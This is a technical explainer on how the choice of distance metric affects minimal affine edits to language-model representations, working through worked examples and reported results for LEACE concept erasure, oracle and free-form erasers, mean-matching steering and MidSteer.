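# What "minimal change" means when a model's representation is edited: the choice of metric in affine erasure and steering

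## What does "minimal change" leave open when a representation is edited?

For every token (a word or a piece of one), each layer of a language model produces a vector of activations, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B. The representation, x, is that vector at one layer and one position. Researchers can replace x with a somewhat different vector while the model runs, and the remaining layers then compute from the new vector. The model's weights don't change. People have used such edits to reduce gender bias in classifiers, lower the toxicity of generated text, and make models refuse requests more or less often.

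Such an edit usually changes more than its target. Unintended changes in features, predictions or abilities are called collateral damage. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a steering vector to the representations of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google. By the time the vector was strong enough to succeed 30 to 40% of the time, the model's performance on other tasks had dropped by 10 to 20%.

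To limit the damage, most methods look for the smallest edit that achieves their goal. Which edit is smallest depends on how distance is measured in a space of several thousand dimensions, and the available measures differ. Sometimes the same edit is smallest under all of them, but in other cases each measure gives a different edit.

### Concepts, mean differences and probes

The starting point is a label. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, treat a concept as a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of text, for instance 1 to toxic strings and 0 to the rest. Run many labelled strings through the model, collect the representations, and the result is two clouds of points. The mean of all the points together is μ. The mean difference, δ, is the gap between the centres of the two clouds:

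δ = E[x | concept present] − E[x | concept absent]

*Selective Steering* (2026) describes this subtraction as the most established way to build a steering vector. Adding δ to a representation moves it the same distance and in the same direction as going from the average example without the concept to the average example with it.

A linear probe is a list of weights, written q or β, with one weight for each coordinate of the representation x. Analysts fit the weights so that the weighted sum qᵀx predicts the concept label. In logistic regression, for example, the predicted probability of the concept is s(βᵀx + b), where b is a constant and s is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability.

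How well this works depends on the label as much as on the network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of Othello games. Probes that classified discs as black or white reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only relative to a model, a layer, a definition of the feature and a dataset. Both δ and q depend on all of those choices, even before a distance is chosen.

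### Erasing a concept and steering towards one

Erasure removes a concept from the representation so that later computation can't use it, while steering moves the representation towards a chosen value of the concept. Singh and colleagues point out that erasing toxicity from a model's representations may well make it produce *more* toxic text, because it can no longer tell toxic text from harmless text. To reduce toxicity, one would instead steer the model by moving the toxic representations to where the harmless ones sit and leaving the harmless ones unchanged.

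The usual standard for erasure is linear guardedness, meaning that no linear classifier predicts the concept better than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that this holds exactly when the two clouds have the same mean, that is, when δ is zero after the edit. They also found a closed formula for the best such eraser.

Erasure and steering both commonly use an affine edit, x → Px + b. The matrix P can shrink, rotate or flatten the space, and the vector b shifts everything by the same amount. Setting P to the identity matrix I and b to the mean difference δ adds δ to every representation. Setting P to zero sends every representation to the single point b, which guards the concept perfectly but destroys everything else the representation held. Since guarding the concept doesn't rule out this useless edit, the edit must also be small.

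Write r(x) for the edited representation and d = r(x) − x for the displacement. The general problem is then to minimise

E[ dᵀMd ]

over all edits that satisfy a constraint on the concept. M is the metric, a positive-definite matrix (one for which dᵀMd is positive whenever d is not zero), and dᵀMd is the squared length of d under that metric. In erasure the constraint applies to the whole population of representations: the two means must coincide. In steering it often applies to one representation at a time. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, require qᵀd = ρ, meaning that the probe's reading must rise by a fixed amount ρ. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, ask for the nearest representation whose reading equals a target c. They leave "nearest" open on purpose, and remark that nothing singles out Euclidean distance as the right notion.

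### How a metric stretches the space

With M = I, dᵀMd is the squared Euclidean length of d. Unless M is a multiple of I, dᵀMd is larger for steps in some directions than for equally long steps in others. In two dimensions, the points x + d that share the same value of dᵀMd form a circle around x when M = I. If M is diagonal and makes dᵀMd nine times as large for a step up as for an equal step to the right, these points form an ellipse three times as wide as it is tall. Nonzero off-diagonal entries in M tilt the ellipse.

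The points at which the probe gives the desired reading form a straight line. If the region of points within a given distance of x expands until it touches that line, the point of contact is the minimal edit. A circular region touches the line where the perpendicular from x meets it, while a long, tilted ellipse generally touches it somewhere else. The line and the probe's reading are the same in both cases, and only how distance from x is measured differs.

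One natural way to weight directions is by the spread of the representations themselves. The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix Σ are the variances of the individual coordinates, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. Real representations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Whitening multiplies the data by Σ^(−1/2) to remove this unevenness, so that every direction has variance one and the coordinates are uncorrelated. After whitening, a displacement d has squared Euclidean length dᵀΣ⁻¹d, so measuring Euclidean distance in the whitened data amounts to choosing M = Σ⁻¹. This is the Mahalanobis metric, under which a step along a low-variance direction counts as longer than an equal step along a high-variance one.

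A two-dimensional example keeps the arithmetic small. Let half of the examples carry the concept, put the overall mean at the origin, and take

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], Σ⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], δ = (1, 0)

Σ is the total covariance, computed over both groups together. The group means are (½, 0) and (−½, 0), so they differ only in the first coordinate, but the two coordinates are positively correlated. The displacements (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have squared Euclidean length 2. Under the Mahalanobis metric, the first has squared length 1 and the second has squared length 5, because the data vary more along the diagonal where both coordinates rise together than along the one where one rises as the other falls.

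### Why a probe is not yet a displacement

A mean difference and a probe's weights are both lists of as many numbers as x has coordinates, but the probe's weights can be a poor choice of vector to add to x. In the example, a least-squares probe for the concept has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ = (1, −1). It weights the second coordinate as heavily as the first, although the groups do not differ there, because subtracting the second coordinate cancels noise. Both x₁ and x₁ − x₂ separate the two means by 1, but x₁ has variance 2 and x₁ − x₂ has variance 1. Adding (1, −1) to x as an edit, however, would lower the second coordinate by 1, a change unrelated to the concept.

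Mathematicians call an object like q a covector. *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching* (2026) compares it to a ruler, which takes a direction and returns a number, whereas a displacement is an arrow. The two transform differently when the coordinates change. If we record the second coordinate in units ten times finer, its values grow tenfold, so the displacement (0, 1) becomes (0, 10). A probe weight of 1 on that coordinate must become 0.1 to keep the reading the same. In general, if x becomes Ax, a displacement d becomes Ad and a probe q becomes A⁻ᵀq (the transposed inverse of A, applied to q). An equation such as "d = q" that holds in one set of coordinates therefore fails in most others.

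*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that the only rule that converts probes into displacements consistently under every invertible change of coordinates is the one that sends every probe to zero. Given a metric M, one can consistently convert a probe with weights q into the displacement M⁻¹q, provided M is also rewritten for the new coordinates. Wang and colleagues write their steering direction in this form, d ∝ M⁻¹q, and add, "Which M to use is the entire question." Adding the probe's weights directly amounts to choosing M = I.

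Yao and colleagues partly accept the objection that a trained network's coordinates are fixed, so Euclidean length is a plain fact about it. Attention layers match "query" vectors against "key" vectors, and one can rescale the queries and compensate in the keys so that lengths and angles change but the model computes the same function. Their argument is weaker for the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer and where most steering takes place, because this rescaling leaves its geometry unchanged. They still ask anyone who draws general conclusions from the geometry to show that it is stable across training runs.

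Experiments also suggest that a probe can read a representation accurately and still give a poor direction for editing it. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained a small transformer to predict the output of a three-state random process, for which they could compute the right prediction for any internal state. Their least-squares probe recovered the state from the representation with a mean squared error of about 0.0001. They then chose a new probe output and moved the representation by the shortest Euclidean displacement that produces it. After this edit, the network's predictions had a squared error of 0.214 relative to the correct ones. With a ridge probe, which penalizes large weights and reads the state forty times less accurately, the error after the edit was 0.002.

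So the least-squares edit met its constraint by the shortest Euclidean route and did almost nothing to the output. The reason lies in the size of the weights. Along each principal axis of the data, the fitted weight is

(covariance with the target) / (variance + k)

where k is the ridge penalty per example, zero for least squares. A quiet axis has tiny variance, so even a trace of accidental covariance earns it an enormous weight, and a minute step along it then satisfies the probe. The same thing happened in Llama-2-7B with the birth years of named people. Here Emneby and colleagues took a person's representation and swapped in another person's component along the probe's direction. With the least-squares probe the error in the predicted decade was 13.7, the same as with no edit at all, against 7.1 for the ridge probe. These are two test beds and two target quantities, and the ridge penalty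 in each was the one that gave the best interventions, which flatters the ridge figures. The failure of the least-squares probe does not depend on that selection. It does suggest that the choice of probe deserves as much suspicion as the choice of metric.

### Where the metric can come from

Some metrics depend on the model's output, which is computed from its final-layer representation, λ. Every token in the vocabulary has an output vector, called its unembedding vector, γ. The dot product of λ with γ is that token's logit, or score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives a probability for every possible next token.

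Researchers compare two such lists of probabilities with the KL divergence. It is the average, taken over the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero when the distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. From a fair coin to one that lands heads 90% of the time it is 0.51, and in the opposite direction it is 0.37. A displacement in λ of any length leaves every probability unchanged if it raises every token's score by the same amount, because the softmax cancels it. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on this mismatch between length and change in probability, since steering vectors of equal Euclidean length can change the predictions by very different amounts.

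The proposals for M fall into four families. The Euclidean metric, M = I, weights every direction equally and is implicitly assumed whenever someone adds a probe's weights to a representation. Activation-covariance metrics weight directions by the spread of x, using either an inverted matrix, as in the Mahalanobis metric, or a non-inverted one, such as the second-moment matrix E[xxᵀ] that Nguyen and colleagues use. The causal inner product comes from the covariance of the unembedding vectors and is designed to make concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language, orthogonal. Output-distribution metrics measure a step by the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after it, which for small steps is approximately a quadratic form known as the Fisher metric. Entesari and colleagues prove that their approximation is accurate near the unedited representation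 but make no claim about large interventions.

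## Why does linear erasure give the same edit under every norm?

The choice of metric doesn't affect which affine map is best for erasing a concept. In *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), Belrose and colleagues prove that the same map removes all linearly readable information about the concept while moving representations the smallest average squared distance, whichever inner product measures that distance.

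### What the edit has to achieve

The concept label z is 0 or 1 for a yes-or-no concept. For a concept with several classes, it is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the class. The cross-covariance matrix Σ_xz contains the covariance of each coordinate of x with each entry of z. Linear guardedness is equivalent to equal class means, and Belrose and colleagues show that the means are equal exactly when Σ_xz is zero.

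If the class means coincide and the loss is a convex function of the classifier's score, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than every constant guess. By Jensen's inequality, a linear classifier's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class mean. Since the class means are all the same point, the classifier gives them the same score, and a constant guess with that score would do at least as well.

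Now suppose that no linear classifier beats the best constant guess. For a yes-or-no concept, that guess is the overall frequency p of the concept. Moving the classifier's weights slightly away from zero can't lower the loss, so the slope of the loss in each weight must be zero at that point. In logistic regression the slope is E[(p − z)x], which is −Cov(x, z), and so the covariance vanishes. The covariance and the means are tied together by

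Cov(x, z) = p(1 − p) δ

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, δ = (1, 0) and half of the examples carry the concept, so Σ_xz = (¼, 0).

"Better than a constant guess" refers here to a convex loss such as cross-entropy, not accuracy. For example, suppose a coordinate is always 0 without the concept, and with the concept is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both means are 0, so the coordinate guards the concept, and a logistic regression on it can't achieve a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess. A threshold at ½ would still classify 95% of a balanced sample correctly.

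For an affine edit, Cov(Px + b, z) = PΣ_xz, because a constant shift doesn't affect a covariance. The edited representation guards the concept if and only if

PΣ_xz = 0

and for a yes-or-no concept this reduces to Pδ = 0. Several older methods satisfy the condition too. One of them is mean projection, which removes the component of x along δ. Such methods guard the concept as completely as LEACE does, but they generally move the representations further.

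### Every eraser in the two-dimensional example

With δ = (1, 0), the condition Pδ = 0 forces the first column of P to be zero and leaves the second column free:

P = [[0, a], [0, b]]

The edit sends (x₁, x₂) to (ax₂, bx₂), a displacement of (ax₂ − x₁, (b − 1)x₂). The variances are 2 and 1 and the covariance is 1, so the mean squared length of the displacement under any metric M works out as

M₁₁ + M₁₁(a − 1)² + 2M₁₂(a − 1)(b − 1) + M₂₂(b − 1)²

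The last three terms sum to the squared length of (a − 1, b − 1) under M, which is positive unless a = b = 1. So for every M, the eraser with the smallest mean squared change sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), and that change is M₁₁. The orthogonal projection, with a = 0 and b = 1, sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂), and its mean squared change is 2M₁₁. These values are 1 and 2 under the Euclidean metric, and any other metric multiplies both by the same M₁₁.

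The best eraser writes x₂ into the first coordinate because that coordinate must lose its connection with the concept but can keep other information. x₂ has the same mean in both groups, and it is the best linear estimate of x₁ that contains no linear trace of the concept. Replacing x₁ with x₂ leaves an average squared error of 1, while replacing it with zero leaves an error of 2.

### Why the metric drops out in general

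Let x̃ = x − μ be the centred representation and c = Pμ + b − μ the change in the mean. The edit then displaces x by (P − I)x̃ + c. Since x̃ averages to zero, the cross term vanishes and c adds cᵀMc to the mean squared displacement. For every positive-definite M, this term is positive unless c = 0, so the best choice of b makes c = 0 and leaves the mean unchanged.

The metric comes next. Any such M has a set of perpendicular axes u₁, u₂, … with positive weights m₁, m₂, …, in terms of which dᵀMd is the sum of mᵢ(uᵢᵀd)². The cost of an edit then becomes a sum with one term for each axis:

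Σᵢ mᵢ E[(uᵢᵀPx̃ − uᵢᵀx̃)²]

Each uᵢᵀP is one row of P, written in the new axes. P can be any matrix, so we can choose each row independently. The constraint PΣ_xz = 0 also splits by row, since it requires each row times Σ_xz to be zero. So for each output direction we solve a separate least-squares problem, finding the combination of coordinates that is uncorrelated with the concept and closest on average to uᵢᵀx̃. The weight mᵢ multiplies the whole of problem i by a positive number, so it doesn't change which combination is closest.

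That removes the weights, but the axes uᵢ still depend on M. To get rid of them too, solve the problem for an arbitrary direction u. Whiten the data by setting y = Wx̃ with W = Σ^(−1/2). The target uᵀx̃ is then tᵀy for some list of weights t, and any candidate replacement is wᵀy for another list w. Because y is white,

E[(tᵀy − wᵀy)²] = |t − w|²

and the average over the data has turned into an ordinary squared length. The constraint says that w must be perpendicular to the columns of WΣ_xz. The nearest such w is t with its projection onto those columns removed. This answer is linear in t, and so in u, which means that one matrix supplies the right row for every direction u at once. It doesn't matter which axes M picks out. Back in the original coordinates, the edit is

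r(x) = x − W⁺P_{WΣ_xz}W(x − μ)

where P_{WΣ_xz} is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_xz, and W⁺ undoes the whitening (it is a pseudo-inverse, which also handles directions in which the data don't vary at all). For a yes-or-no concept the formula shrinks to

r(x) = x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

So the edit applies the least-squares probe Σ⁻¹δ to x and moves x along the mean difference δ. In the example, the probe's output is x₁ − x₂, and subtracting this from the first coordinate gives (x₂, x₂).

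The Σ⁻¹ in this formula comes from averaging over the data, not from measuring distance with the Mahalanobis metric. The mean square of wᵀx̃ over the data is wᵀΣw under any M, so using the Euclidean metric from the start gives the same Σ⁻¹. Whitening with a different matrix can also give the same eraser. *Measurement-Gated Provenance Attenuation for Frozen EEG Representations* (2026), which erases information about the source from representations of EEG recordings, whitens with the covariance within each group instead of the total covariance. In those coordinates, the best eraser is the matrix closest to the identity that sends the whitened mean difference to zero. This is also LEACE, because the within-group and total covariances differ only by a multiple of δδᵀ, so switching between them rescales the vector Σ⁻¹δ without changing its direction.

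A common shortcut for erasing a concept is to subtract from x its component along the normalised mean difference. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is exactly LEACE when the data are whitened, with mean zero and identity covariance. Real activations have neither property, and the further they are from whitened, the more the shortcut can change x beyond what erasure requires.

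### How far the argument reaches

The proof requires M to be the same at every x. Belrose and colleagues remark that M can stand for a local quadratic approximation to a measure such as the KL divergence, which is correct if the same approximation is used at every x. But the best approximation usually changes from one representation to the next. If the squared length of each displacement is multiplied by a weight that depends on x, the weight stays inside the average and the formula contains a weighted covariance instead of Σ, so the metric does change the eraser.

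M may also assign zero length to some directions. LEACE is then still a minimiser, but not the only one, because changes along those directions don't add to the edit's length under M.

The constraint must also treat each row of P separately, and quite a few do. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a second constraint that protects a chosen task, and the problem still splits into separate pieces with one optimum. Gaintseva and colleagues require PΣ_xz = −Σ_xz, which reverses the sign of the representation's linear link with the concept. The smallest edit that does this is LEACE with the displacement doubled. They prove this result for Euclidean distance, but the same row-by-row argument extends it to every M.

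Unlike linear erasure, steering one representation to a probe reading gives an edit that depends on M. The condition qᵀd = ρ constrains a weighted sum of the output coordinates, so a larger step in one coordinate can make up for a smaller step in another. The problem therefore can't be solved separately for each coordinate.

### Orthogonal and oblique projections

Before LEACE, most work on linear erasure assumed that the eraser should be an orthogonal projection, because it moves each point to the nearest point of a subspace. Belrose and colleagues point out that this is true, but applies only when the subspace that must contain the edited points is already fixed. Linear guardedness only requires P to map certain directions to zero, so we are still free to choose where the edited points end up.

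In the example, the orthogonal projection moves every point to the vertical axis, where x₁ = 0. LEACE moves every point horizontally to the diagonal, where x₁ = x₂. Both maps send δ to zero, but the points are closer on average to the diagonal than to the vertical axis because the data stretch along the diagonal. The original data have a total variance of 3, of which LEACE keeps 2 and the orthogonal projection keeps 1. LEACE's map is called an oblique projection because applying it a second time changes nothing (P² = P), but it doesn't move points at right angles to the target subspace.

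The metric does matter if we first require every point to land on the vertical axis, as the orthogonal projection does. Under the Mahalanobis metric, the point on that axis nearest to (x₁, x₂) is (0, x₂ − x₁/2). Moving each point there doesn't even erase the concept, because the two groups' means then differ by ½ in the second coordinate. Perhaps the intuition that erasure must depend on a metric comes from fixing the target in advance like this.

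A drawback of oblique projections is that they can lengthen vectors. In the example, LEACE sends (0, 1) to (1, 1), which is √2 times as long. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives the general bound. If a linear map keeps one unit direction exactly and deletes another, and their dot product is ρ, then the map must stretch some vector by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). Here the kept direction is the diagonal and ρ is 1/√2, so the bound is √2. The bound grows without limit as the two directions approach each other.

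When Belrose and colleagues erased a concept at every layer of a language model in turn, the stretching made the representations at certain layers in some models grow until the numbers overflowed. To prevent this, they computed whether the edit would raise the total variance and, if so, mixed P with the orthogonal projection Q in the proportion that keeps the variance unchanged. Any mixture of two erasers is also an eraser, because PΣ_xz = 0 and QΣ_xz = 0 imply the same for αP + (1 − α)Q. The mixed edit is no longer minimal, but its mean squared distance is never larger than that of Q.

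A small average distance also doesn't guarantee that any particular other feature is preserved. LEACE makes x₁ − x₂ zero for every input in the example, so the network loses anything else it was reading from that combination. *Hidden not Deleted* notes more generally that LEACE minimises distortion without assuming that an unrelated task can survive the edit.

### The test on biographies

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE in 2023 on short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's gender and profession. They ran each biography through BERT, an early language model from Google, and took the last layer's vector for a marker at the start of the text. They then erased gender from those vectors and tried to predict it from the edited vectors with logistic regression.

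"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" compares LEACE with two earlier methods. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) trains a gender classifier, projects out the direction it relies on, and repeats. RLACE uses gradient descent to find a projection, optimizing it against a classifier that tries to recover gender. The paper tests both at ranks (numbers of directions removed) from 1 to 100. LEACE removed one direction and was the only method to reduce gender prediction to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster.

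In the second half of the test, the accuracy of profession prediction fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. To measure bias, the researchers calculated the gap between the shares of women and men whom the classifier identified correctly in each profession. The root mean square of these gaps fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's gap and its percentage of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

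These are good numbers, but about two thirds of the reduction in the gap disappeared when Belrose and colleagues re-fitted the profession classifier on the erased vectors. Its accuracy rose to 78.1%, and the gap climbed back to 0.158. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because LEACE equalises the mean representation of men and women over the whole population, while the gap compares men and women *within* a profession. The mean representations of male and female nurses may still differ after the edit, and a new classifier can use that difference.

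The theorem also doesn't stop a nonlinear classifier from recovering gender. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) used a version of the same biographies that covers 28 professions. They learned a projection meant to make the whole distribution of representations the same for both genders, whereas LEACE equalises only the means. In one configuration, they first applied an orthogonal version of LEACE and then reduced BERT's vectors to 150 dimensions. A small neural network could then predict gender with 55.9% accuracy, compared with 99.4% before the edit and 53.5% for guessing. Profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%, a loss of more than 14 points, compared with 2 points in the 2023 test. The two tests used different classifiers, so their figures aren't exactly comparable, but the gap suggests that hiding gender from a nonlinear classifier reduces profession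 accuracy much more.

The biography test compares LEACE with other erasers. It could not have compared metrics, because every metric would have produced the same edit. It also doesn't show how erasure changes the text a language model writes.

### Erasers that know the label

LEACE sees only x when it edits. Sometimes the editor also knows the true label of each example, as researchers often do when they study a model on labelled data. EleutherAI, a research organisation whose members include authors of LEACE, describes the best eraser for this situation in a blog post and calls it oracle LEACE. The edit regresses x on z, the reverse of what a probe does, and keeps the residual, with a constant added to preserve the mean:

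x′ = x − Σ_xz Σ_zz⁺ (z − E[z])

where Σ_zz is the covariance of the labels. For a yes-or-no concept this is simply x + (p − z)δ. If the classes are balanced, every example without the concept moves by half of δ and every example with it moves by half of δ in the opposite direction. The two clouds slide together until their centres meet. Once again the problem splits by output direction, and once again the edit is the smallest under every M.

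In an intermediate case, EleutherAI's *Free Form LEACE* gives the best eraser among all functions of x, not just affine ones. It replaces the label with f(x), the probability of the concept given x. This probability is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions, which limits the method in practice.

For a yes-or-no concept, the affine, free-form and oracle erasers have a common form. Let g be the prediction of the label on which the eraser relies, and let R² be the share of the label's variance that g explains. Then the displacement and its average cost are

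d = −(g − p)δ / R²

E[dᵀMd] = δᵀMδ · p(1 − p) / R²

For LEACE, g is the best linear prediction of the label from x. For the free-form version it is f(x), and for the oracle it is the label itself, with R² = 1. All three move x along δ, and M affects the mean squared size of the edit only through the common factor δᵀMδ. A better prediction of the label permits a smaller edit. In the example, the best linear prediction explains a quarter of the variance of z, so the mean squared size under the Euclidean metric is 1 for LEACE and ¼ for the oracle.

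The oracle's edit is smaller, but because it depends on the label, it can write the label into the representation in a nonlinear form. Suppose a coordinate takes only whole-number values, and its mean is 0.3 higher for examples with the concept than for those without it. The oracle subtracts 0.15 from every example with the concept and adds 0.15 to every example without it. The means now agree, but a nonlinear classifier can recover the label perfectly from the fractional part of the coordinate. EleutherAI reports from preliminary experiments that deep networks trained from scratch on data edited this way often extracted the concept *better* than networks trained on the original data. It advises using the oracle only on a frozen model, which can't adapt to such traces. Ordinary LEACE doesn't have this risk because a function of x alone can't contain more information about z than x did.

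### When the concept fills the whole space

LEACE deletes as many directions as the rank of Σ_xz. For a concept with k classes, that rank is at most k − 1, far below the dimension of a representation. Erasing 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT deletes 17 directions. LEACE also works when z is a list of continuous measurements, if "guarded" means that no linear regression predicts z with a lower squared error than a constant does. If z is as long as x and Σ_xz is invertible, only P = 0 satisfies PΣ_xz = 0. The edit then sends every representation to the mean μ, and it is minimal under every metric because no other affine map satisfies the constraint.

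Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with medical data in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*. They wanted to remove from a model's representation of a patient's full record whatever a clinician's summary already contained, to see what else the model had captured. In a worked example, the full representation has four independent factors. The summary contains an exact copy of the first, a noisy copy of the second (correlation 0.7), and very noisy copies of the other two (correlation 0.3). Each factor has some covariance with its copy, so Σ_xz is invertible and LEACE returns zero, erasing the two factors with correlation 0.3 as completely as the first.

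Subtracting a regression on the summary, as the oracle does, keeps much more information. In the same example, 91% of the variance of each weakly shared factor remains linearly recoverable from the residual, but so does 51% of the variance of the second factor, which Tello Ayala and colleagues wanted to remove. In their own solution, they give up complete erasure. They whiten both representations, find the directions in which the two correlate, and delete only those whose correlation exceeds a threshold. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 removes the first two factors entirely and leaves the last two untouched.

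## When does the metric decide a steering edit?

The choice of metric makes no difference in linear erasure, because erasure constrains every output direction of the edited representation separately. Steering towards a chosen probe reading constrains only one number. In Llama-3-8B, whose representations have 4,096 coordinates, the displacement can still vary in 4,095 independent directions without changing the reading, and the metric determines which displacement is used.

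### The smallest edit for one probe reading

Let q be the probe's weights and ρ the amount by which its reading should rise. We want the displacement d that satisfies qᵀd = ρ and has the smallest squared length dᵀMd. It is

d = ρM⁻¹q / (qᵀM⁻¹q)

To check this, note first that qᵀd equals ρ, because the denominator cancels. Any other displacement with the same effect on the reading is d + e, where qᵀe = 0. Its squared length is

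dᵀMd + 2dᵀMe + eᵀMe

Md is a multiple of q, so the middle term is a multiple of qᵀe, which is zero. The last term is positive unless e is zero. Every alternative is therefore longer than d, whose squared length is ρ²/(qᵀM⁻¹q).

In the running example, Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. Suppose the probe reads the first coordinate, q = (1, 0), and the edit must raise that coordinate by ρ = 1. The edit then has the form (1, t), and the choice of metric determines only t. The table gives the edit that each of three metrics selects and its squared length under all three.

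| Edit | Smallest under | Cost under I | Cost under Σ⁻¹ | Cost under Σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | M = I | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0.5) | M = Σ⁻¹ | 1.25 | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| (1, −1) | M = Σ | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Each edit is the smallest only under the metric it minimizes. Under the Mahalanobis metric (M = Σ⁻¹), the value for the edit (1, −1) is ten times the value for (1, 0.5). All three edits raise the probe's reading by exactly 1, so that reading can't be used to determine which edit is best for the model.

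In the data, the second coordinate rises by 0.5 on average when the first rises by 1 (the covariance, 1, divided by the variance, 2), and the Mahalanobis edit raises the second coordinate by the same amount. With M = Σ, moves along high-variance directions have the largest norm, so the edit lowers the second coordinate to reduce movement along the diagonal, where the data vary most. If the two coordinates were uncorrelated, all three metrics would select (1, 0). More generally, a metric gives the Euclidean answer exactly when Mq is a multiple of q.

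The smallest edit also depends on the probe. For the least-squares probe q = Σ⁻¹δ, the Mahalanobis edit points along M⁻¹q = ΣΣ⁻¹δ = δ, the mean difference. So under the Mahalanobis metric, adding a multiple of δ is the smallest edit that changes this probe's output by a given amount.

### Why moving one reading is easier than erasing

LEACE, the least-squares eraser, sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂) in this example. This sets the least-squares probe x₁ − x₂ to zero for every representation. If that were the only goal, there would be a shorter edit in Euclidean terms, which moves each point to the nearest point on the diagonal:

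(x₁, x₂) → ((x₁ + x₂)/2, (x₁ + x₂)/2)

Its mean squared displacement is ½, while LEACE's is 1. This seems to contradict the claim that LEACE makes the smallest change of any eraser under every metric.

But the shorter edit doesn't erase the concept. It moves the group means from (½, 0) and (−½, 0) to (¼, ¼) and (−¼, −¼). The means still differ by 1 in x₁ + x₂, as they did before the edit, so a new classifier can use that sum to tell the groups apart. To prevent this, the means have to be made equal in both coordinates, and then the choice of metric no longer affects the edit.

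### Steering by matching means

Something similar happens in a common form of steering. Singh and colleagues change only the representations that carry the unwanted concept, and require their mean after the edit to equal the mean of the other group. The average displacement of the edited representations must then be the gap between the two means, Δ, which is −δ when the edit removes the concept and δ when the edit adds it.

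Now write each displacement as d = Δ + e, where e averages to zero over the edited group. The cross term vanishes and

E[dᵀMd] = ΔᵀMΔ + E[eᵀMe]

The average of the squared lengths is at least the squared length of the average, which is Jensen's inequality for squared length. The second term is zero only if e is zero for every representation, so whatever M is, the smallest edit moves all of them by the same vector Δ.

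Singh and colleagues prove the result for Euclidean distance and affine edits, and offer it as a justification for the common practice of adding a steering vector. The argument above is slightly more general because it does not assume that the edit is affine, and it holds for any convex measure of a displacement's size, provided that the measure is the same at every x.

If the constraint fixed only the average probe reading, E[qᵀd] = ρ, the smallest edit would still move every representation by the same vector, but that vector would be ρM⁻¹q / (qᵀM⁻¹q), which depends on the metric M. Constraining an average makes the edit a translation, and fixing the whole mean also makes that translation independent of M.

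The metric can still matter at one step, when the editor decides which representations carry the concept. When Singh and colleagues reduced toxicity in generated text, they edited a representation only if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the harmless one, and which mean is closer depends on the metric. In their gender experiments, they instead used a small neural network, which identified the gender correctly for 96.8% of held-out examples.

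### Switching one concept for another

The common shortcut for erasure subtracts the component of x along s, the mean difference scaled to unit length. The standard recipe for switching one concept to another subtracts that component twice:

x → x − 2(sᵀx)s

Gaintseva and colleagues prove that on whitened data with mean zero, this recipe is the same as the reversal described earlier, which doubles LEACE's displacement. On such data the whitening matrix is the identity and the cross-covariance is a multiple of δ, so LEACE's projection becomes a projection onto s.

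Reversal is symmetric, which is often unwanted. An edit that turns horses into motorcycles this way also turns motorcycles into horses. It also treats everything that isn't a horse as a motorcycle, although most of the data are neither. Gaintseva and colleagues therefore propose MidSteer, which asks for something more specific: after the edit, the representation's cross-covariance with the source label z₁ must equal the cross-covariance that it originally had with the target label z₂. Write σ₁ and σ₂ for these two cross-covariances. For a single pair of concepts, the smallest edit works out as

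x → x + (σ₂ − σ₁) · σ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (σ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹σ₁)

A least-squares probe measures how much of the source concept is present, and the edit moves x along σ₂ − σ₁ in proportion to that amount. If the source concept is "horse", for example, a representation of a motorcycle hardly moves when the probe's output on it is close to zero. Setting σ₂ = 0 gives LEACE, and setting σ₂ = −σ₁ gives the reversal. The theorem is for Euclidean distance, but the constraint again fixes each output direction separately, so the same edit is smallest under every metric M.

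In one experiment, Gaintseva and colleagues used the standard recipe, the covariance-aware reversal and MidSteer to turn horses into motorcycles in SDXL, an image generator. They scored the images with CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a word. On prompts about horses, the motorcycle score rose from 49.1 to about 69 with all three methods. On prompts about motorcycles, it fell from 70.7 to about 53 with the standard recipe and the reversal, but stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer.

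To check for side effects on other animals, the researchers used the FID, a distance between two sets of images, to measure how much the pictures of cows changed. The FID was 42.7 for the standard recipe, 25.2 for the reversal and 23.9 for MidSteer. The standard recipe is the reversal with Σ replaced by the identity, so most of the improvement comes from using the real covariance. As in LEACE, though, that covariance doesn't come from the metric.

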